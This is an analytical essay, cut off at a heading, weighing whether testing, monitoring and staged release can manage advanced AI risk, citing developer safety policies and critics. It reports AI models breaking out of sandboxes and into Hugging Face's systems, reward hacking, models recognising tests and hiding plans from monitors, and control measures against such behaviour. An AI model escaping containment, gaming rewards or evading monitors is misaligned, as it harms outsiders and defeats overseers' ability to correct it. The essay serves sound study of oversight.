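# Are testing, monitoring and iterative deployment enough to manage the risks of advanced AI?

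## What ordinary safety practice is and what "enough" could mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers manage risks much as drug and car makers do, by testing a model, releasing it in stages, monitoring its use and fixing problems. People disagree about whether this is enough for systems that act on their own, may recognise when they are being tested, and could cause irreversible damage. Some think these practices are enough if developers keep improving them. Others think trial and error fails for this technology because a single error could be so severe that nobody could try again. A third group wants the stricter methods of aviation and nuclear power, where an operator has to show that a system is safe before switching it on.

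Part of the disagreement is about facts. Part of it comes from people meaning different things by "the practices" and by "enough".

### The loop

Safety work in most industries is a cycle. Engineers list the ways a product could hurt someone, design against them and test the result. The company releases the product to a few people before offering it widely, monitors it in use, investigates failures and applies what it learns to the next design.

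Drugs are a standard example. A company tries a new drug on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then often on thousands. Regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve it, because a trial of a few thousand people will usually miss a harm that affects one patient in fifty thousand. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after US regulators approved it, after a later trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking the drug than among people taking a placebo.

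The correction came years late, and the delay harmed patients. It was possible because the harm occurred one patient at a time, so statisticians could count the cases, and because Merck could withdraw the pills. The loop works only if society can notice and survive the errors and the maker can withdraw the product.

### Written thresholds

AI developers call their version of this "iterative deployment". They release successive systems in limited steps and use what they learn from each to make the next one safer. They begin by identifying hazards, largely on paper. Since September 2023 they have published policies that list the dangerous abilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve such policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at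 which a model could enable severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an area only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage) and can measure how close a model has come. The harm must also be new, in the sense that existing tools do not already allow it, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Each area has two thresholds:

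- **High** means that a model significantly worsens an existing danger, for instance by automating whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.
- **Critical** means that a model opens up a danger with no ready precedent, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, and undertakes to halt further development until it has specified what adequate ones would be.

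In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the upper threshold, Critical cyber ability. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A developer can have good reasons to revise its framework just as its models reach the upper threshold, but the revision makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company kept its commitments.

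Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) sets four thresholds. The first covers AI systems that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers systems that could help well-funded teams make new ones. The third covers systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage with lasting consequences, and the fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research. Anthropic thinks that at each threshold a developer should make a strong argument that the catastrophe in question has not become significantly more likely. Since early 2026, however, it no longer promises to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do. It prescribes no fixed set of tests, but weighs the evidence in a Risk Report that it publishes every three to six months.

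Anthropic counts the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI-driven research seems likely to double the pace of progress. The company may already have crossed it. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, relaying a Gizmodo account, reports that Anthropic treats the threshold as reached in its stock-market filing of 10 November 2026.

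Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0 when METR compared the policies. Its thresholds, called "critical capability levels", are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. DeepMind sorts them into three categories: misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend.

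### Testing, release and repair

Developers check a model against these thresholds through pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing its abilities and behaviour before they release it or put it to use. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework describes a first round of scalable tests that serve as proxies for the real danger. OpenAI also weighs evidence from human experts and outside testers. It treats the results of any single round as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

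Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested, and this evaluation awareness may change how it behaves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to break a model's safeguards before someone with worse intentions does. Anthropic pays outsiders for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model past its restrictions. It has also built an automated system to look for them, with the goal of matching or beating everything the paid outsiders found against its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) declares that goal met in October, based on the company's own assessment.

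Release then goes by stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three, with a safety review before a model moves up:

1. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside.
2. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use it for practical work. The term covers any use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release.
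3. In external deployment, outside people and organisations get it.

Access can differ among customers even at the last stage. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from filters that everyone else meets.

Monitoring means watching a system in use to detect and stop harmful behaviour, and most of it is done by software. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described fast filters that would check requests and answers as they pass. Slower models would review the traffic afterwards, with a cheap model flagging anything suspicious for a stronger one. Staff would patch newly found jailbreaks. OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use in which the model has tools.

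How well this works depends on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes out its plan to cheat is easy to catch. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company's leaders have proposed a series of agreed capability limits. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and monitorability would be the main test at the first one.

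No single measure is reliable, so developers combine several. Engineers call this defence in depth, and the aim is that harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. The arrangement is weaker than it looks if the safeguards share a weakness. A model that could recognise tests and keep its plans out of its written reasoning might use much the same skill to get past both the evaluations and the monitors. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

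The last steps are investigation and correction. OpenAI says that its staff grade the severity of an incident, look for the root cause, contain the damage and change whatever let it happen. A developer can also withdraw a model or return to an earlier version. This is simple while the model runs only on servers the developer controls. Once outsiders have copies of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall every copy.

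OpenAI had to use this part of the loop more than once in 2026. In July, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone, cut its training systems off from the live internet and strengthened its other safeguards. On 20 September, a model in training got past the network barriers through a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. OpenAI has also built a control that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command.

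So OpenAI did complete the loop by finding the faults and changing its systems. The company could survive these failures, and the disagreement is about whether it could survive the next ones.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The answer may not be the same for every sort of harm.

Misuse is harm that people do with the help of an AI system. Iterative deployment handles it much as ordinary computer security does, with attackers finding a hole and the company closing it. That is tolerable for fraud or spam but a poor plan for preventing a pandemic. OpenAI accepts this in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, which acknowledges that new dangers may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. At least in writing, then, a leading developer has already stopped relying on trial and error alone for the worst kinds of misuse.

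An accident is harm that nobody intended, whether it comes from a mistake or from misalignment. For example, an AI agent told to tidy a company's files might delete the wrong ones. The loop of testing, monitoring and iterative deployment is best suited to accidents like this, as long as they stay small, because someone notices the harm, traces the fault and improves the next version.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It differs in kind from the other two because it removes the ability to make corrections, which the rest of the loop relies on. A developer can learn a great deal from such a failure and have no way to apply it.

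OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses "loss of control" more loosely, to include a model evading its developer's or user's controls and conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, such as extortion or theft. The Hugging Face break-in arguably qualifies under that definition, but not under the narrower one, since OpenAI could still stop and change its models. The company calls most of its risk tiers for loss of control exploratory, so its measurements are least settled for the risk that testing, monitoring and iterative deployment do least to manage.

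### Three readings of "enough"

Whether testing, monitoring and iterative deployment are enough depends on what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI pledges to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, and Anthropic asks whether catastrophe has become "significantly more likely". Neither company gives a number for the probability it would accept, so much depends on the judgement of whoever approves the release.

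The larger ambiguity is which practices have to be enough. One reading is that they are the practices developers follow now, under policies they write themselves and on evidence they mostly gather themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed Anthropic's new reports for their transparency but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting. There is some evidence that self-reporting can miss things. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the public Risk Report of August understated how fast the company's development was accelerating. To its credit, Anthropic had invited them in.

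The question can also be about the same practices carried out to the standard of the best-run hazardous industries. Developers admit they are some way from that standard. OpenAI describes safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting) as a goal it is working towards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

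The broadest reading of "ordinary safety practice" includes any practice in which people learn from failure, however well it is carried out. The question then is whether a method that depends on learning from mistakes can be safe for advanced AI at all.

If present practice is enough, a stricter version should be too, unless the strictness creates new dangers, such as letting a careless competitor take the lead. If either is enough, then learning from failure can work in principle.

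People who say that trial and error fails dispute the broadest reading, and therefore the other two as well. Better laboratories and more honest reports would do little to change their minds, because they object to depending on a failure that people may not survive or be able to reverse. Advocates of aviation and nuclear methods dispute only that present practice is enough. They think people can run a very dangerous technology safely, but at a standard that AI developers do not yet meet. Those who defend the familiar practices dispute none of the three readings. They reject the demand that developers reach the nuclear standard before going further, and they can admit plenty of faults in present practice as long as testing, monitoring and iterative deployment correct them faster than new dangers arrive.

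The same evidence can therefore be damning on one reading and nearly irrelevant on another. If a company skips a test it promised to run, that counts against present practice but is little evidence about whether the test would have been enough if run properly. If a model passed every test, behaved well through months of competent monitoring, and then did something irreversible, that would count against all three.

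## The case that familiar practices are enough

People defend the familiar practices on two different grounds. AI developers expect their systems to start transforming the world within a few years, and they think they will learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the transformation to take decades. They think people can control AI with the kinds of measures that already keep stock exchanges and computer networks reasonably safe.

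### Learning from one system to the next

The developers' argument is clearest in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025. It begins by describing how OpenAI changed its view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single moment when systems that solved toy problems would turn into systems that changed the world. A company that expects such a jump can learn little from its current, weak systems, and can only practise for the jump by treating them with much more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI now thinks of the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

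If progress is continuous in this way, the next system will resemble the current one, so the current one's faults are evidence about the next one's. Some faults appear only when many people use a system for purposes its developer didn't foresee, so the developer has to release it to find them. Releasing systems in small steps also gives everyone else time to get used to the technology. OpenAI concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

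A company that released nothing for three years out of caution and then released its latest model would confront the public with the kind of jump in capability it wanted to avoid. OpenAI observes that people who expected AI to advance in a jump thought the release of ChatGPT made safe AGI less likely, while those who expected gradual progress thought it was a chance to learn.

Google DeepMind relies on a similar assumption, which it calls "approximate continuity", in its 2025 report on technical AGI safety. It expects no large leaps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, DeepMind can test its safety methods on each generation of models and find its mistakes while the consequences are still small. The assumption doesn't limit how fast ability grows over time, though. If AI systems take over much of the research, the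 inputs themselves could grow very fast.

Danger can also appear suddenly even when ability improves gradually. Someone learning to pick locks gets a little better every week, but a given lock still opens for the first time in a particular week. Similarly, a model might get slightly better at noticing tests with each version, and one version would still be the first to notice often enough to pass tests it should fail.

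OpenAI qualifies its argument more than its critics usually acknowledge. It concedes that lessons from earlier models and other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The possible harms it lists include an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and it accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits. In that case it might test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself. It hopes to use capable AI to align still more capable AI, but admits that nobody has proved this will work.

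The first of these concessions matters most, because the whole argument depends on lessons carrying over. OpenAI can reply that lessons only have to carry over most of the time, provided its other safeguards cover the cases where they don't. That reply is reasonable for errors a company can survive, but it also means that continuity alone does not make iterative deployment safe.

### What happened with GPT-2

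In its 2025 statement, OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of its old, excessive caution, which it attributed to the belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. The language model, announced in February 2019, could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared malicious use, but gave some news outlets a demonstration version. It then released part of the model, and the rest some months later. Many academics thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

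Miles Brundage, who took part in the decisions about GPT-2 and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputed this account. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage praised most of the statement but said none of the caution over GPT-2 came from a belief in sudden AGI. He described GPT-2 as an early case of iterative deployment, in which OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said many security experts thanked OpenAI for doing so.

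The dispute over GPT-2 matters because the two accounts of its release support different rules. If OpenAI was cautious only because it held a mistaken theory, it can drop the caution along with the theory. If the release was an example of iterative deployment, caution is part of the method. The developer holds a model back while unsure of its risks and eases the restrictions as evidence comes in. Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to justify a delay.

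Brundage is a good witness to the motives because he was there, but he is only one witness. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Its later behaviour does not fully match his fear. In August 2026 it paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out a danger, so it did not wait for proof of the danger before acting.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that successive OpenAI models would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that gradual release can expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. He called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Drug companies also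 learn from the people who take a new drug, but participants in early trials have consented, and regulators supervise the trials.

### Continuous does not mean slow

The most detailed reply came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. MIRI published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* under the name of a single author, who did not claim to speak for the institute.

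People who forecast AI progress call it continuous when new results fall on the line they would have drawn through earlier ones, even if that line is steep. The MIRI author points out that OpenAI expects AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and expects the resulting world to differ from ours more than ours differs from the 1500s. Being able to predict such a change does not make it easier to manage. The author also describes OpenAI's forecast as centuries of change compressed into a few years, which somewhat overstates it, because OpenAI said when the transformation would start but not how long it would take.

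The objection still holds without the overstatement. Learning from a system takes time, because the developer has to notice a fault, find its cause, repair it and check the repair. Meanwhile, AI abilities keep improving. If they improve only a little during a round of repairs, the next release will be similar enough for the developer to apply what it learned, but if they improve a lot, the lesson will be of little use. The argument for iterative deployment therefore depends on progress being slow relative to the time repairs take, whereas OpenAI argued only that progress is continuous.

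OpenAI also says it treats safety as a science, learning from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The MIRI author objects that scientists can use a theory to decide against an experiment, and that being scientific doesn't require running one that might kill everyone. The author compares OpenAI's language to a tobacco industry advertisement of 1954 and a Mobil advertisement of 1997, both of which stressed how much scientists did not yet know. The comparison is harsh, because the tobacco industry was casting doubt on a harm that was already happening, whereas OpenAI volunteers that grave harm is possible. In all three cases, though, companies treat uncertainty as a reason to carry on.

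The reply's most damaging objection is to OpenAI's hope that AI will help work out how to prevent misalignment. This requires a system capable enough to do the research but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where either threshold lies, or whether the two differ. In 2023, OpenAI said that its existing methods would not scale to superintelligence, because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI left out this warning and gave 2022 research on AI-written critiques as an example of a method that scales, though that research came before the warning.

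The MIRI author wants OpenAI to stop racing and to hold off building its systems until it has shown that they will not cause human extinction. OpenAI would presumably answer that it cannot learn how to make such systems safe without building something close to them. Both sides agree that the key assumption is unproven, but they disagree about who should bear the risk in the meantime.

### Catching a misaligned model

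*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, makes the more modest case that developers will probably not understand alignment well enough to get it right the first time, but can manage without that understanding if they reliably catch their failures. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters.

In this procedure, the developer trains the model as usual and audits it during training with many methods at once. Some auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. Others examine the model's internals for signs of what it is representing (interpretability), or prompt it outside its usual role as an assistant. If they find a warning sign, the team looks for the approximate cause, makes a change and restarts training from a point before the problem appeared. It repeats this until the warnings stop. The team keeps monitoring the model after release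 and looks for causes again if it finds a serious warning sign. If the same failures keep returning, the team changes its plans and explains as well as it can why alignment seems infeasible.

Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model and found reward hacking, in which a model games a task's scoring without doing what the task was for. Anthropic adjusted its training, and the problem became less severe but did not disappear.

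The plan works only if the loop needs fairly few attempts to produce a model that shows no warning signs, and if such a model is very likely to be aligned. The Anthropic researcher supports the second claim by describing what a deceptive model would have to do to get through. It would have to plan harm without leaving any trace in its written reasoning or in the parts of its internal workings that people can read, even while testers manipulated both. It would also have to tell a real opportunity to do harm from a large number of staged ones, all without being much better at reasoning than the people checking its work. The researcher thinks half a dozen well-built checks would catch any such model, although that depends on whether the checks fail independently.

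The weak point is repeating training until a model passes. Discarding the models that fail the checks leaves a mixture of aligned models and misaligned ones that evade detection. Suppose that aligned models always pass and that one misaligned model in a hundred also passes. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, then out of 10,000 attempts about 5,000 aligned and 50 misaligned models pass, so about one passing model in a hundred is misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, about 100 aligned and 99 misaligned models pass the same tests, so about half of the passing models are misaligned.

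A long run of failures suggests that aligned models are rare, so the developer should have less trust in a model that eventually passes the checks. The developer should trust it even less if the changes between attempts teach the model to pass without fixing the fault. The Anthropic researcher acknowledges this selection pressure. The developer might safely repeat the loop thousands of times with a full set of excellent checks, but a handful of attempts could be too many with two or three checks and some bad luck.

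The researcher also acknowledges that the plan gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety and covers only early AGI, at roughly the level of human experts. A more capable model might get past the checks in ways no human tester would think of. The researcher hopes that by then, trustworthy AI systems will be doing much of the safety research. The MIRI author attacked OpenAI's plan for relying on the same hope, but this plan does more to check that the AI systems doing the research deserve trust.

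When the essay appeared, its author could write that there were almost no cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 complicates that record but does not overturn it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the break-in happened during an internal evaluation of models running with reduced safeguards. The evaluation did reveal the misbehaviour, but only after it had harmed outsiders.

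### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they think people and institutions decide how it enters the world and can stay in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They do not mean that its effects will be minor. They present this as a worldview and a median forecast, and say they cannot be certain of it.

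They distinguish several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, which individuals and firms then adopt. Finally, society reorganises around the products, which may require new laws and new kinds of firm. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so rapid invention does not imply rapid social change.

Electricity is their main precedent. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in productivity. Factory owners gained little by installing electric motors in buildings designed for steam. The gains came after they redesigned the factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers, all of which they had to learn by experiment.

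Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI is adopted even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testers miss. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting illness that a doctor had already spotted.

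The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours because it could play against itself and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars also learn through repeated practice, but engineers needed more than two decades to get them working because they could expand each round of practice only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably the "capability-reliability gap". They have since co-authored a paper proposing that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

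Use can also be widespread but light. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Slow diffusion helps with safety because it leaves time to correct mistakes. If hospitals adopt a tool one by one, the first few can discover that it does not work. Regulators can also respond. They introduced new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. On this view, testing, monitoring and repair can keep up with AI because people adopt it no faster than they can learn to use it.

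### Power and the means of limiting it

The other half of the argument is about control. Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. A system can be extremely capable without having much power. A chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else, because nobody has connected it to anything else. People have also become more powerful over the centuries by building better tools, including AI, without much change in their brains.

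It follows that people should concentrate on limiting what AI systems can reach and do. Narayanan and Kapoor take their methods from established engineering fields:

- **Audits** check, before deployment and at intervals afterwards, how well a system does what it is for. Monitoring covers the time in between and calls in a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour.
- **Fail-safes** put a system into a harmless state when part of it breaks.
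- **Circuit breakers** stop activity automatically once it passes a set limit, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast.
- **Least privilege** is the rule in computer security that a program or person gets only the access that a task requires.
- **Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a piece of software meets its specification.

Most of these practices do not depend on the system having good aims. For example, an agent without access to the payroll system cannot take money from it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and does not seem particularly hard.

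They credit alignment work with reducing harmful and biased outputs but doubt that it can prevent misuse. A model asked to write a polite message to an accounts department cannot tell whether the sender is a colleague or a fraudster. It could judge better with wide access to the user's personal data, but that would break the principle of least privilege and create a target for data thieves. Filters, safer browsers and staff trained to spot fraudulent email are better defences against it.

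Banks, hospitals and power companies would have to apply many of these controls themselves, since they decide what an AI system can access. So when Narayanan and Kapoor say that familiar practices are enough, they mean much more than the tests and monitors that AI companies run now.

### Resilience or restriction

Misuse is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because criminals can use AI without waiting for society to reorganise. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs but argued that AI creates dangers that even its developers do not foresee, so governments may have to block the sale of some systems. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), conceding that their case about misuse does not rest on slow diffusion. It rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from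 a new ability, and on how much governments and firms invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

They think restrictions on AI would break down easily. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck. Researchers everywhere know the main techniques, and models whose weights anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A ban would therefore delay the spread of AI by only a few months unless governments kept extending it, to open models, to publications and perhaps to the movement of researchers. American officials once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled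 the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

They base their model for resilience on the history of computer security. When self-spreading malicious programs appeared, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at repairing it, and governments did not ration computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than an unaided human have been free for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether or not an attacker had used AI.

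Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject every restriction. They call export controls on chips a modest measure and think voluntary tests before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. Their argument is also not against regulation in general. A legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that it does not extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

The cyber precedent is encouraging but has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a while, and that fifteen-year-olds knocked some of the biggest shopping sites and search engines offline. Societies can tolerate a year like that, but a year in which attackers had the upper hand with engineered diseases would be much harder to accept, because better defences would come too late for the people who died. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the American government's record on resilience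 as underwhelming. They think familiar methods would be enough if governments used them, but they doubt that governments are doing so.

### The exchange with AI 2027

The best-known opponents of this view belong to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. Its scenario *AI 2027*, also published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and quickly become superintelligent. The group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor a few months later in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

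They argue that the boldest users, rather than the most careful institutions, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one survey were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without asking anyone. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules about using their own models and are unusually good at using them.

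Doctors' use of chatbots is strong evidence against the claim that institutions slow everything down. It is weaker evidence that people are losing control, since a doctor who consults a chatbot can still ignore its advice. The point about AI companies is harder to answer, because a developer can use a new model in its own research almost immediately.

The AI Futures Project replies that although self-driving cars have taken a long time to develop, teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the cars' slow progress to the amount of data current systems need, which may fall. It agrees that AI progress will be gradual in a mathematical sense, but compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous and still dangerous to ski.

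The AI Futures Project considers control very valuable while AI is near the human level, but doubts that control without alignment would hold against a superintelligent opponent. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who said that good passwords are enough against every attacker except Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which nothing can stop. The group argues that the sensible course is to avoid creating such an opponent, which makes alignment necessary.

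Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that much of this did not address their argument. They do not think self-improvement leads to superintelligence, because an AI system cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. It still has to run real experiments, satisfy regulators and get people to trust it. This is a good answer for hospitals and factories, but a weaker one to the worry about a system that stops asking for permission.

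*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection to the reasoning. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The criticism is limited but fair, because slow diffusion is evidence about how people take up a technology and only weak evidence about what the technology could do by itself.

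In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, act independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agreed that if it arrived within ten years, AI would not be a normal technology and Narayanan and Kapoor's framework would have failed. The three signatories from the *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it any time soon, because they think a system can become that capable only through long experience in the real world.

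All the signatories agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. They wanted developers to treat every system as possibly misaligned and to avoid giving AI autonomous control of critical systems. They also wanted independent auditors to evaluate models regularly during training. Several of these demands go beyond what AI companies do now, so even the leading sceptics of superintelligence do not defend present practice.

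### Since then

Events in 2026 have challenged parts of the framework. The joint statement had described AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that could not work on its own for long. In May 2026, in a newsletter also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticised Google for withholding the code and logs, and pointed out that its "single prompt" was thousands of lines long. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

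That is a concession about ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis allows for fast progress in ability. Automated research would be a more serious problem for the thesis. In a passage quoted in the Asterisk statement, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reportedly now treats its own threshold for automated AI research as reached. Faster research at one company is a step toward recursive self-improvement, though it is not yet a self-sustaining loop. Meanwhile, their opponents have turned from forecasting to policy. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

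Both May pieces came before the Hugging Face break-in, but their framework can explain much of it. The models reached systems they should not have had access to, which is a failure of least privilege, and OpenAI's repairs were ordinary engineering. The incident fits less well with their claim that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than while they develop it, because OpenAI used the model primarily responsible only internally.

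### A few years or several decades

The two arguments do not together show that familiar practices are enough whichever forecast is right, because they depend on incompatible conditions.

Both forecasts could be true, since a transformation might start within a few years and take decades to finish. The two sides disagree about what holds it back. OpenAI thinks a sufficiently capable system could help with almost any problem, so the main limit is AI's ability. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limit is often something else, and that institutions, habits and the consequences of mistakes will hold AI back however capable it becomes.

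The developers therefore try to make the model itself trustworthy, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not rely on its trustworthiness at all. Anthropic's plan depends heavily on trustworthy models because the company intends to hand safety research over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would also be slow to give AI the independence that automated research requires.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, the developers' method has plenty of time to work. Companies can release a model, watch it for years and repair it before much depends on it. If OpenAI is right, slow uptake will not provide that time, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed. The case for familiar practices would then rest on the developers' argument alone, which is weakest when companies have the least time to find and fix faults between one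 system and the next.

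## The case that trial and error fails for advanced AI

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it, enough of them survive to respond, they understand the cause, and they correct it before the next failure that matters. A toaster maker can easily meet these conditions. When a toaster burns the bread, nobody dies, an engineer finds the faulty thermostat, and the next batch has a better one.

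People who think trial and error fails for advanced AI mostly accept that it works for toasters, drugs and today's chatbots. They expect at least one of the four conditions to stop holding as AI systems become more capable, but they disagree about which. Which one fails matters because a remedy for one failure may not help with another. For example, releasing models more gradually leaves more time for repairs but doesn't reveal hidden faults.

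### Failures that nobody sees

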